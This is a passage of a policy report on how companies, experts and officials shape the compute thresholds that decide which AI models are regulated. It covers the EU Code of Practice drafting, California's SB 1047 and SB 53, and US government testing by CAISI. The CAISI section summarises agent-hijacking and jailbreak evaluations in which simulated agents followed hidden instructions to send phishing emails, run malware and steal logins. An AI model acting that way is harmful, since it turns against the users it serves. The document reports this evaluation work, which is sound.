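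Cimino replied that the harm figures came straight from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to look at them again. California uses the figures to define the catastrophic risks that a large developer must assess and describe, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A figure that is reasonable for a documentation requirement may be much too high as a condition for emergency action.

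The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position in other ways. In June the company had suggested licensing outside evaluators and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier AI, including New York's RAISE Act, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim concludes that business interests won. Cimino said the draft left out some things the company wants, and promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

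Hashim's explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the prediction for a company far above the threshold. Such a company can accept a low compute number that doesn't affect it and save its effort for the duties and the enforcement powers. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's request for 10^25 would have called it the strictest of the companies and missed the provisions that mattered most to it.

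OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026 that included audits by outside firms and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, objected that the most important requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet. A company can support a duty without giving up much while nobody can enforce it. It can also support replacing a compute threshold with a capability threshold without giving up much if reliable tests aren't available yet.

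### Does self-interest make an argument wrong?

A company's motive is a reason to check its argument, but the argument sometimes turns out to be right. Microsoft was right that people who modify a model may not know the base model's operation count. Erben and colleagues also recommended Microsoft's preferred threshold, 10^26, to the Commission, and they supported it with forecasts and a method. Their agreement is some evidence for that number, but it would be stronger evidence if they had not relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

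Self-interest distorts a company's choice of evidence more than its reasoning, and a regulator reading a submission cannot tell what the company has left out. Statements that go against a company's interest are therefore more informative. Microsoft has complained about compute thresholds, but it told the German government that compute was the most practical measure available, ahead of the amount of training data or money invested. Critics who want to abolish compute thresholds have to explain why a company bound by them disagrees.

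When a company asks to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the Commission could make the submission more useful by asking the company to list its own models between the two numbers, with their operation counts and full safety results, and to let officials repeat a few of the tests. A company with a good case would risk little by agreeing, apart from some trade secrets that the AI Office could keep confidential.

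## Drafting the Code of Practice: who was heard

The drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shows what a proceeding to revise the 10^25 threshold might look like, though the European Commission has not yet held one. The voluntary Code describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, while companies, campaigners, academics and governments commented on successive drafts. Many of the same people would probably take part in a review of the threshold.

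The Code's chapter on safety and security places demanding duties only on providers of models with systemic risk, so its drafters had to guess how many companies the threshold would cover. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to respond, for example by updating the threshold or giving providers a quick way to contest their classification, so they were in effect relying on it to keep the group small.

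### How the drafting worked

The Commission appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical precautions, and governance within companies. The AI Office chose these experts partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical precautions.

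| Stage | Published | Time for written comments | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Summer 2024 | Closed in September | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Not in the drafts |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The AI Act had called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, so the experts were ten weeks late.

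The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports about 1,000 participants, including officials from member states and international observers. They could attend working group meetings, where they gave spoken feedback, questioned the chairs and answered polls. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants. There is a practical case for such workshops, because a company that must run a test knows better than most whether it can. But the workshops also let companies hear and answer the chairs' objections, which they could not do in a written comment.

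The Commission used a simpler procedure for its guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. In the Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office set out its preliminary positions and invited written comments in a single round. It explained how it chose its numbers, so critics could challenge specific calculations. For example, it proposed 10^22 operations as the cut-off for a general-purpose model because text and image models with a billion parameters typically use about that many. The Commission published the final guidelines eight weeks after comments closed, with a cut-off ten times higher.

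A delegated act on the 10^25 threshold would resemble the guidelines more than the Code, because the Commission would write it and it would set a number. The Code is still the better record of influence, because its successive drafts show which provisions changed and when.

### The lobbying investigation

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on EU policy, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers that Google, Microsoft and others had sent to governments. *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the Code.

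The reported list of firms invited to the provider workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. For the working group meetings, they submitted questions in advance on an online platform where others could vote on which to ask, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants said they couldn't unmute themselves or post comments, and that deadlines to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had seen the document for discussion. Sources also said they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

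Google, by contrast, had complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the headcount, since fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations were on the list for the provider workshops. But most of the others had at most a few minutes in a crowded online meeting.

The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe dedicated workshops for providers. The Commission could have defended the workshops as necessary. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, whom the investigators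 interviewed, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

The chairs do not seem to have answered the investigation directly. Their July statement describes the safety chapter as the product of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mentions "difficult trade-offs" without naming them.

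The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, which led the consortium, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the parent company of another member, Intellera, sells generative AI services. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the investigators' sources, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With more than 300 submissions and a few weeks to prepare a draft, a chair may read only the summaries. The investigators did not show that any summary was slanted.

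### Two provisions, draft by draft

Comparing the drafts with the companies' requests is a more direct test of influence. The best document for this is the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint paper by unnamed model providers that is now in Germany's public lobby register. Two of its requests concerned discrimination and outside testing.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Outside assessment before release |
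|---|---|---|
| First draft | Listed as a systemic risk | Proposed, with little detail on who could do it |
| Second draft | Compulsory, but only for illegal discrimination | Required if the provider can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
| Providers' request | Remove it from the compulsory list | Optional, and encouraged only if both conditions hold |
| Third draft | Optional | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
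| Final Code | Not on the compulsory list | Required unless the model is comparably safe to an existing one or the provider can't find an evaluator |

The providers got what they wanted on discrimination, which they argued depends mostly on how someone uses a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. Civil society had wanted the category broadened. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale", because discrimination against a small minority might otherwise escape attention. After the third draft, providers no longer had to assess discrimination, only four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

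The providers had much less success on outside assessment. The second draft required it for models that might add new risk or came from companies without the right expertise. The providers wanted it only encouraged, and only for models that met both conditions. Suppose that, out of ten models, six might add new risk, three come from companies without the right expertise, and two of these meet both conditions. The second draft would require outside assessment of seven models, while the providers would encourage it for two and require it for none. The chairs instead made assessment the normal rule. The providers had also called deep access for outside testers a "red line" and wanted to limit them to an API. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the final text, under which evaluators must get adequate access, such as access to the model's internal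 activations and to versions with the fewest safeguards.

### What the comparison can prove

In the discrimination case, a request came before a matching change, but this does not show that the request caused it. The joint paper mentions that the chairs had raised the removal of discrimination as an open question in their feedback form. They may have had their own doubts, or added the question because companies had complained about the first draft. Only the chairs' internal notes or the minutes of the provider workshops could settle this.

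The investigators emphasized that Google and Microsoft asked for the change in identical words, and took this as evidence of coordination. An ordinary explanation may be that both companies drew on the joint paper, which contains phrases the investigators quote from the companies' own papers. Companies may lawfully write a shared position, but a regulator should count it as one argument, however many firms submit it.

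The chairs also had a legal reason. They read the AI Act as limiting systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a mediocre model can discriminate as badly as an excellent one. Several of the Act's negotiators disagreed. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, they wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the agreement. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaigners and researchers, added that the Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones.

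The evidence establishes two elements of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, industry action and a change in the industry's favour. Whether the change harmed the public interest depends on which reading of the Act is right, and no court has decided that. The answer also matters for the compute threshold, because the chairs' reading supports a higher one.

Another weakness of the method is that its conclusion depends on the examples chosen. Someone who traced only discrimination would conclude that industry wrote the Code, but would think industry had lost after tracing only outside assessment. A fair test would involve listing every request from every side, deciding beforehand what counts as success, and comparing each side's success rate. Even that would miss provisions the chairs never proposed because they expected companies to refuse.

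In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first one did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code as shaped "to a significant extent by industry participation". Companies had unusual leverage because the Code is voluntary, and a Code without signatures would have been embarrassing. Meta refused to sign. A provider can't opt out of a compute threshold, so companies would have less power over a delegated act changing one, although they could still sue and would still hold most of the data.

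### Requests to keep evidence back

Some of the providers' less conspicuous requests concerned information that a threshold review would need. The joint paper opposed reporting the number and type of chips and proposed broad estimate bands instead. Erben and colleagues' preferred way of calculating training compute requires those hardware figures. The providers also wanted to remove the duty to document a model's reach. Without that documentation, officials could hardly use the number of users as a test of systemic risk.

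Energy reporting, another check on compute figures, has already led to a dispute. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse providers from recording energy consumption in some circumstances, although the Act requires it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry she opened in response in early 2026. The Commission had replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. On that view, once the independent experts have finished, no EU institution can correct an individual provision that companies have weakened.

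### The permanent channels of 2026

The drafting groups finished their work in 2025. The Commission now hears from companies and other outsiders through several standing bodies, in addition to the scientific panel.

| Body | Who sits in it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code | Working out with the Commission how to apply the Code |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, plus five permanent members | Advising the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act |
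| Expert Forum on Frontier AI | European developers, investors, industrial companies and other experts | Supporting Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI |

The Advisory Forum is the most mixed of the three. The Commission chose its members from more than 700 applicants, and the permanent seats belong to the EU's agencies for fundamental rights (FRA) and cybersecurity and to three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). The Act requires a balance of interests. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by ECNL, a group that supports non-profit organisations, counts 36 of the forum's members, about a fifth, as registered non-profits. That figure is only a rough measure of public-interest representation, since trade associations often register as non-profits. The forum first met on 19 June 2026. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report,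 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

The Expert Forum has a different job, which is to help strengthen Europe's AI industry. The AI Office sought senior people from that industry in a call for members that closed on 12 March 2026. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* assigns the forum no supervisory role. But the AI Office also enforces the threshold, and it will regularly hear from European firms that may want a higher one, in a forum whose agreed goal is competitiveness.

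The Signatory Taskforce is closest to the evidence. At its third meeting, the Commission and the companies discussed how to forecast when future models will reach new levels of risk. The Commission was considering forecasts pooled across the industry, covering compute capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data supply, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Erben and colleagues' method for setting a threshold starts from much the same projections. If the Commission used the pooled forecasts to set a threshold, a high estimate of compute growth would justify a higher one, which would benefit the companies supplying the estimate. The Commission could limit this problem by publishing the forecasts with their assumptions and asking the scientific panel to check them against independent data before proposing a threshold.

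## California: an expert report, a vetoed board and a yearly review

Since 2024 California has tried three ways of getting expert help with its AI threshold. Legislators first passed SB 1047, which would have created a nine-member board with the power to block changes to the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and instead asked three scholars for a report, which came out in June 2025. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires civil servants in the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the threshold, starting by 1 January 2027.

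### A board that could block a new number

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have had the same duties if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both operation counts every year by regulation, and each new figure would have needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models before taking effect.

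*SB 1047* divided the board's seats as follows:

| Seats | Who would fill them | Who would appoint them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member of the open-source community | Governor |
| 1 | A member of the AI industry | Governor |
| 1 | An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| 1 | An expert in AI safety | Governor |
| 1 | An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
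| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | Anyone; the bill named no field | Senate Rules Committee |

No member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The industry seat therefore could not have gone to an employee of a leading developer, and would probably have gone to someone from a smaller developer or a firm that builds on other companies' models. Many of these firms also have a stake, because they want the threshold to stay above their next model. But the industry member would have had only one vote in nine. The Governor would have appointed five members and could have dismissed them at will, so a company that wanted to influence the board would have done better to lobby the Governor.

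The bill required the agency to consider similar federal thresholds, comments from interested groups, and the computation behind covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Only the last is direct evidence of danger, and it comes entirely from models above the threshold. If the smallest dangerous model on record had used 4 × 10^26 operations, the agency would have had a good argument for raising the number, but it would have had no comparable record of dangerous models below 10^26. The European Commission's record from provider notices has the same gap.

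The vetoed bill would have produced unusually good evidence about covered models. Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted audit reports, but the section that created the board gave the board no power to see them.

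The cost condition would also have limited what the agency and the board could do, because the law would have covered only models that met both the computation and cost tests. If computation costs one dollar per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26 operations, and the two tests coincide. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with less is not covered, even if the agency has cut the computation threshold to 10^25. The agency could always have raised the effective threshold, but could have lowered it only as far as the price of computation allowed. The developer would have assessed the cost itself, using average market prices.

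### Who wrote the Working Group's report

According to a California State Senate press release, Newsom wanted an empirical, science-based analysis of frontier models and their risks. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's findings.

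The report has 23 authors: 14 from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. Another 24 people, including Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the draft. None of the 47 is listed as affiliated with an AI company. However, the list doesn't show whether a professor also holds shares in such a company or advises one, which SB 1047 would have treated as a reason to keep that person off the board.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April, receiving more than 60. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter, so industry's share was between 25% and 50%. The online form asked five broad questions and invited links to published work. It did not ask for data, and the group promised not to publish individual responses.

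That promise may have encouraged candour, but it means outsiders can't trace who influenced the report. Some commenters thought compute thresholds were necessary, and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The final version criticises reliance on compute alone more strongly than the draft did. Companies that dislike compute thresholds may have asked for the change, but so may academics who doubt that the thresholds work.

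Bommasani and colleagues did not accept every objection. Some commenters criticized their use of the tobacco and oil industries as examples of why governments should verify what companies tell them, arguing that AI companies publish far more about safety than those industries did. The group kept the examples but added that it was not suggesting AI companies had the same motives.

A few respondents published their comments. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed with the group that different AI policies need different criteria for deciding whom they cover.

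### Compute against the alternatives

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent in another field:

| What the threshold measures | Precedent | When the result is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its staff or revenue | Firms with ten or fewer employees need not keep some workplace injury records | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek |
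| The cost of building the model, such as training compute | Factories need an air permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year | Estimated before training | Predicts risk poorly and dates quickly |
| The model's abilities or risks in tests | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | EU rules are stricter for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers of open models may not know who uses them |

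The experts recommended choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could use company size, and one that wants to prevent misuse could use test results. They concluded that training compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as an easily applied first filter. They also said officials should be able to replace the measure as well as update its value.

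They gave three practical reasons to depart from the ideal measure. Developers need to know early whether a law covers them, the measurement has to be workable, and outsiders should be able to check it. On the last point, they cited earlier AI rules in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and very few concluded that they were.

The report does not recommend a specific number for the threshold. The group drew on published research and the history of other industries, and ran no tests of its own. That evidence was enough to show what kind of threshold California should use, but not whether 10^26 was too high or too low.

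SB 53 follows part of this advice by using compute as a first filter. Its heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue, although the group had warned against ordinary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue can train one of the world's strongest models and avoid those duties.

### What the Department of Technology must weigh

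Three definitions in SB 53 are up for review each year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the aim for each: "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The department must take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules on catastrophic risk;
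- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and governmental entities;
- how early a company can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law covers it;
- how simple that question is to answer;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The last three factors closely match the practical considerations in the Working Group's report, which came out three months before the law. The factors on timing and simplicity favour the existing compute threshold. The factor on verification favours capability tests, because outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check an operation count. A department that applies the list faithfully will probably keep the compute threshold, although the Working Group, which inspired the list, advised against using compute alone.

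SB 1047's threshold was meant to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53's review covers only whether a model is at the frontier, so the department could recommend a higher number without showing that any model is safe. Its recommendation will still depend on how it defines "at the frontier". Projections put about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, and Erben and colleagues would cover only the top 10 to 20, which suggests raising the number. But if the largest training runs now use about 10^27 operations, the current threshold is a tenth of that. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold at that ratio to cover about 15 models a year, so by that measure 10^26 is about right.

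The statute's list of groups the department must hear leaves out consumer organisations and safety campaigners. The word "including" allows the department to hear them anyway, but it is only required to hear the listed groups, such as industry.

The factor on federal rules could have the largest effect. The department must align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, as in the draft bill Anthropic circulated, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same threshold, a tenth of California's current one, unless the federal law displaced California's. A company can therefore influence the California review by lobbying in Washington.

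### The 2026 call for input

The California Department of Technology collected comments through a web form in the spring of 2026. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited anyone to respond, with a field for each definition, and offered information sessions on how to take part. It warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name. This improves on the Working Group's process because, if the comments are published, readers could compare what each company asked for with what the department recommends.

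The form also told people not to send confidential or proprietary information. Developers treat operation counts and detailed safety results as trade secrets, so this excluded the evidence the department needs most. A company can argue for 10^27 without supporting figures, and the review section gives the department no power to demand them. Developers do report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the review section does not mention them.

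Other evidence will come from what developers must publish under SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), co-written by Cuéllar and two other members of the Working Group, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own precautions and officials verifying their claims. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Two companies can therefore describe similar models in ways that cannot be compared. Developers whose models fall below 10^26 operations need not publish anything.

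The department said it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June, seven months before its report was due. The White House issued its order on classified cyber tests on 2 June, and Illinois adopted the 10^26 threshold in July. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month, and in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The department can still consider these events through its own research, but it won't have the public's views on what they mean for the definitions.

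The State of California's register showed no report filed by early August. On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adds mandatory standards to SB 53's disclosure duties, companies near the threshold will have more reason to dispute the definitions.

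### Moving the number, or keeping it

Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue has trained its best model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and wants California to raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26. Under SB 1047, it would have needed to persuade the agency and then the board. One regulation would have released the model from the law without a vote by the Legislature. The ban on financial interests would have kept the developer's staff off the board, but it would not have stopped the developer from lobbying the officials who appointed the board's members.

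Under SB 53 the same developer has to persuade the department, then both houses of the Legislature and the Governor, and its rivals and critics can oppose it at each stage. This makes it harder to change the threshold quietly, but legislators can be pressured too. They weakened SB 53 itself after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

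A developer that wants to keep the current threshold has a much easier task. If its model used 8 × 10^25 operations and the department recommends lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the developer only has to stop one bill. The Legislature also has no deadline for acting on the recommendation. SB 1047 had a milder form of the same bias, because 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. If training methods keep improving and capable models need less computation, the delay will favour companies whose models fall just below the threshold.

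## CAISI and NIST: government testing as evidence

California's Department of Technology must consider federal thresholds in its yearly review, but the US government no longer has a compute threshold. It can test leading models, sometimes before release, through CAISI, part of the measurement agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026. It has published only a few evaluations, mostly of Chinese models that anyone can download, and its 2026 reports give no figures for training compute.

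### A duty to update and a body to test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American AI threshold. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protections against theft and its safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both figures were provisional. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and then "update as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

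This duty was firmer than the EU's "when necessary", although "as needed" still let the Secretary decide whether to make a change. The order did not specify what evidence an update required. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 and required quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had changed the threshold.

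The government's AI testing body remained in place after the threshold ended. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. CAISI became the AI industry's main federal contact for testing. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

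CAISI has had unstable leadership and little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year. According to two former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

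### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's best-known study compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the study. Some benchmarks were public, and others were built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

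| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions |
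| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |

In a hijacking test, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for a user. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model does not refuse it. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models on these tests.

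The design is open to criticism for its choice of American models, which came from only two companies. Hansen (2025), a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, noted that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have narrowed the gap on misleading answers. The test of political content also covered only the Chinese government's narratives, so it could not have shown whether American models repeat the U.S. government's narratives.

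CAISI also used different American models for different results. It used the best one to compare ability, but it compared cost using GPT-5-mini, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes. Both choices are defensible, but the study does not show that any one American model was both the most capable and the cheapest.

The security results depend on how CAISI ran the models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, not the company's online service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services that their developers control and can protect with extra filters. The jailbreaking figures may therefore partly compare a model alone with a model plus its developer's defences. That is the right comparison for a business that downloads DeepSeek, but it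 is less informative about the security of DeepSeek's app.

Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion from the study. "American AI dominates", he said, and the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. Lutnick's exaggeration is not a reason to dismiss a gap as large as 94% to 8%. But the government chose the models to test by nationality, whereas a regulator revising a threshold would need to choose them by training compute.

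The study can support either reading of the EU's Act. Training DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V3.1, probably took about half of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. If V3.1 also stayed below the threshold, its gap behind GPT-5 supports leaving it out under the relative definition. Someone more concerned with harm could answer that a widely downloaded model that complies with 94% of malicious requests deserves supervision. They would also need evidence that its answers were useful to an attacker, which a compliance rate does not provide.

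### The evaluations of 2026

In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models. In its next evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro that ranking. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, from cyber tasks to mathematics, and committed to the list before it had any results. Developers who report their own scores can choose which tests to include after seeing the results.

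To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method psychologists use to score exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5's odds would be 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance. Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance.

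CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to match American models that were only two months old. The two comparisons differ by six months, in which time leading training compute doubles at the growth rate Heim and Koessler estimate. DeepSeek wanted its model to look strong, but a provider contesting its classification under the AI Act would want its model to look weak and could choose benchmarks accordingly.

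The same evaluation found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and performance. This differs from the 2025 finding on cost and is unfavorable to American companies. CAISI published it anyway, which is some evidence that its measurements were independent of Lutnick's message.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful evaluation from that year for a threshold dispute. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber ability.

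The ExploitBench benchmark measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. CAISI also warned that people who run the model themselves can remove its safeguards, so its refusals give little protection against a determined attacker.

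CAISI's testing shows that a model's capability scores depend on how the tests are run. Using a prompt that Z.ai recommends raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%. CAISI's scores on one popular programming benchmark also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and the amount of text a model may produce. A legal threshold based on test scores would have to specify all of these settings. Otherwise, a provider near the threshold could change them to get a different result.

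By then it was unclear whether CAISI was free to publish. On 10 June Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed accounts that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. CAISI (2026) nevertheless released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described CAISI as no longer publishing its research.

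### What developers hand over, and who may publish

MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the testing body in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to test in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies may take part.

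The agreements are voluntary, while the EU's AI Office can compel access. NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they do not always do so. This cooperation is valuable because testers learn little about what a model could do when it refuses their requests. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off. It left on the refusals built into the models themselves, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

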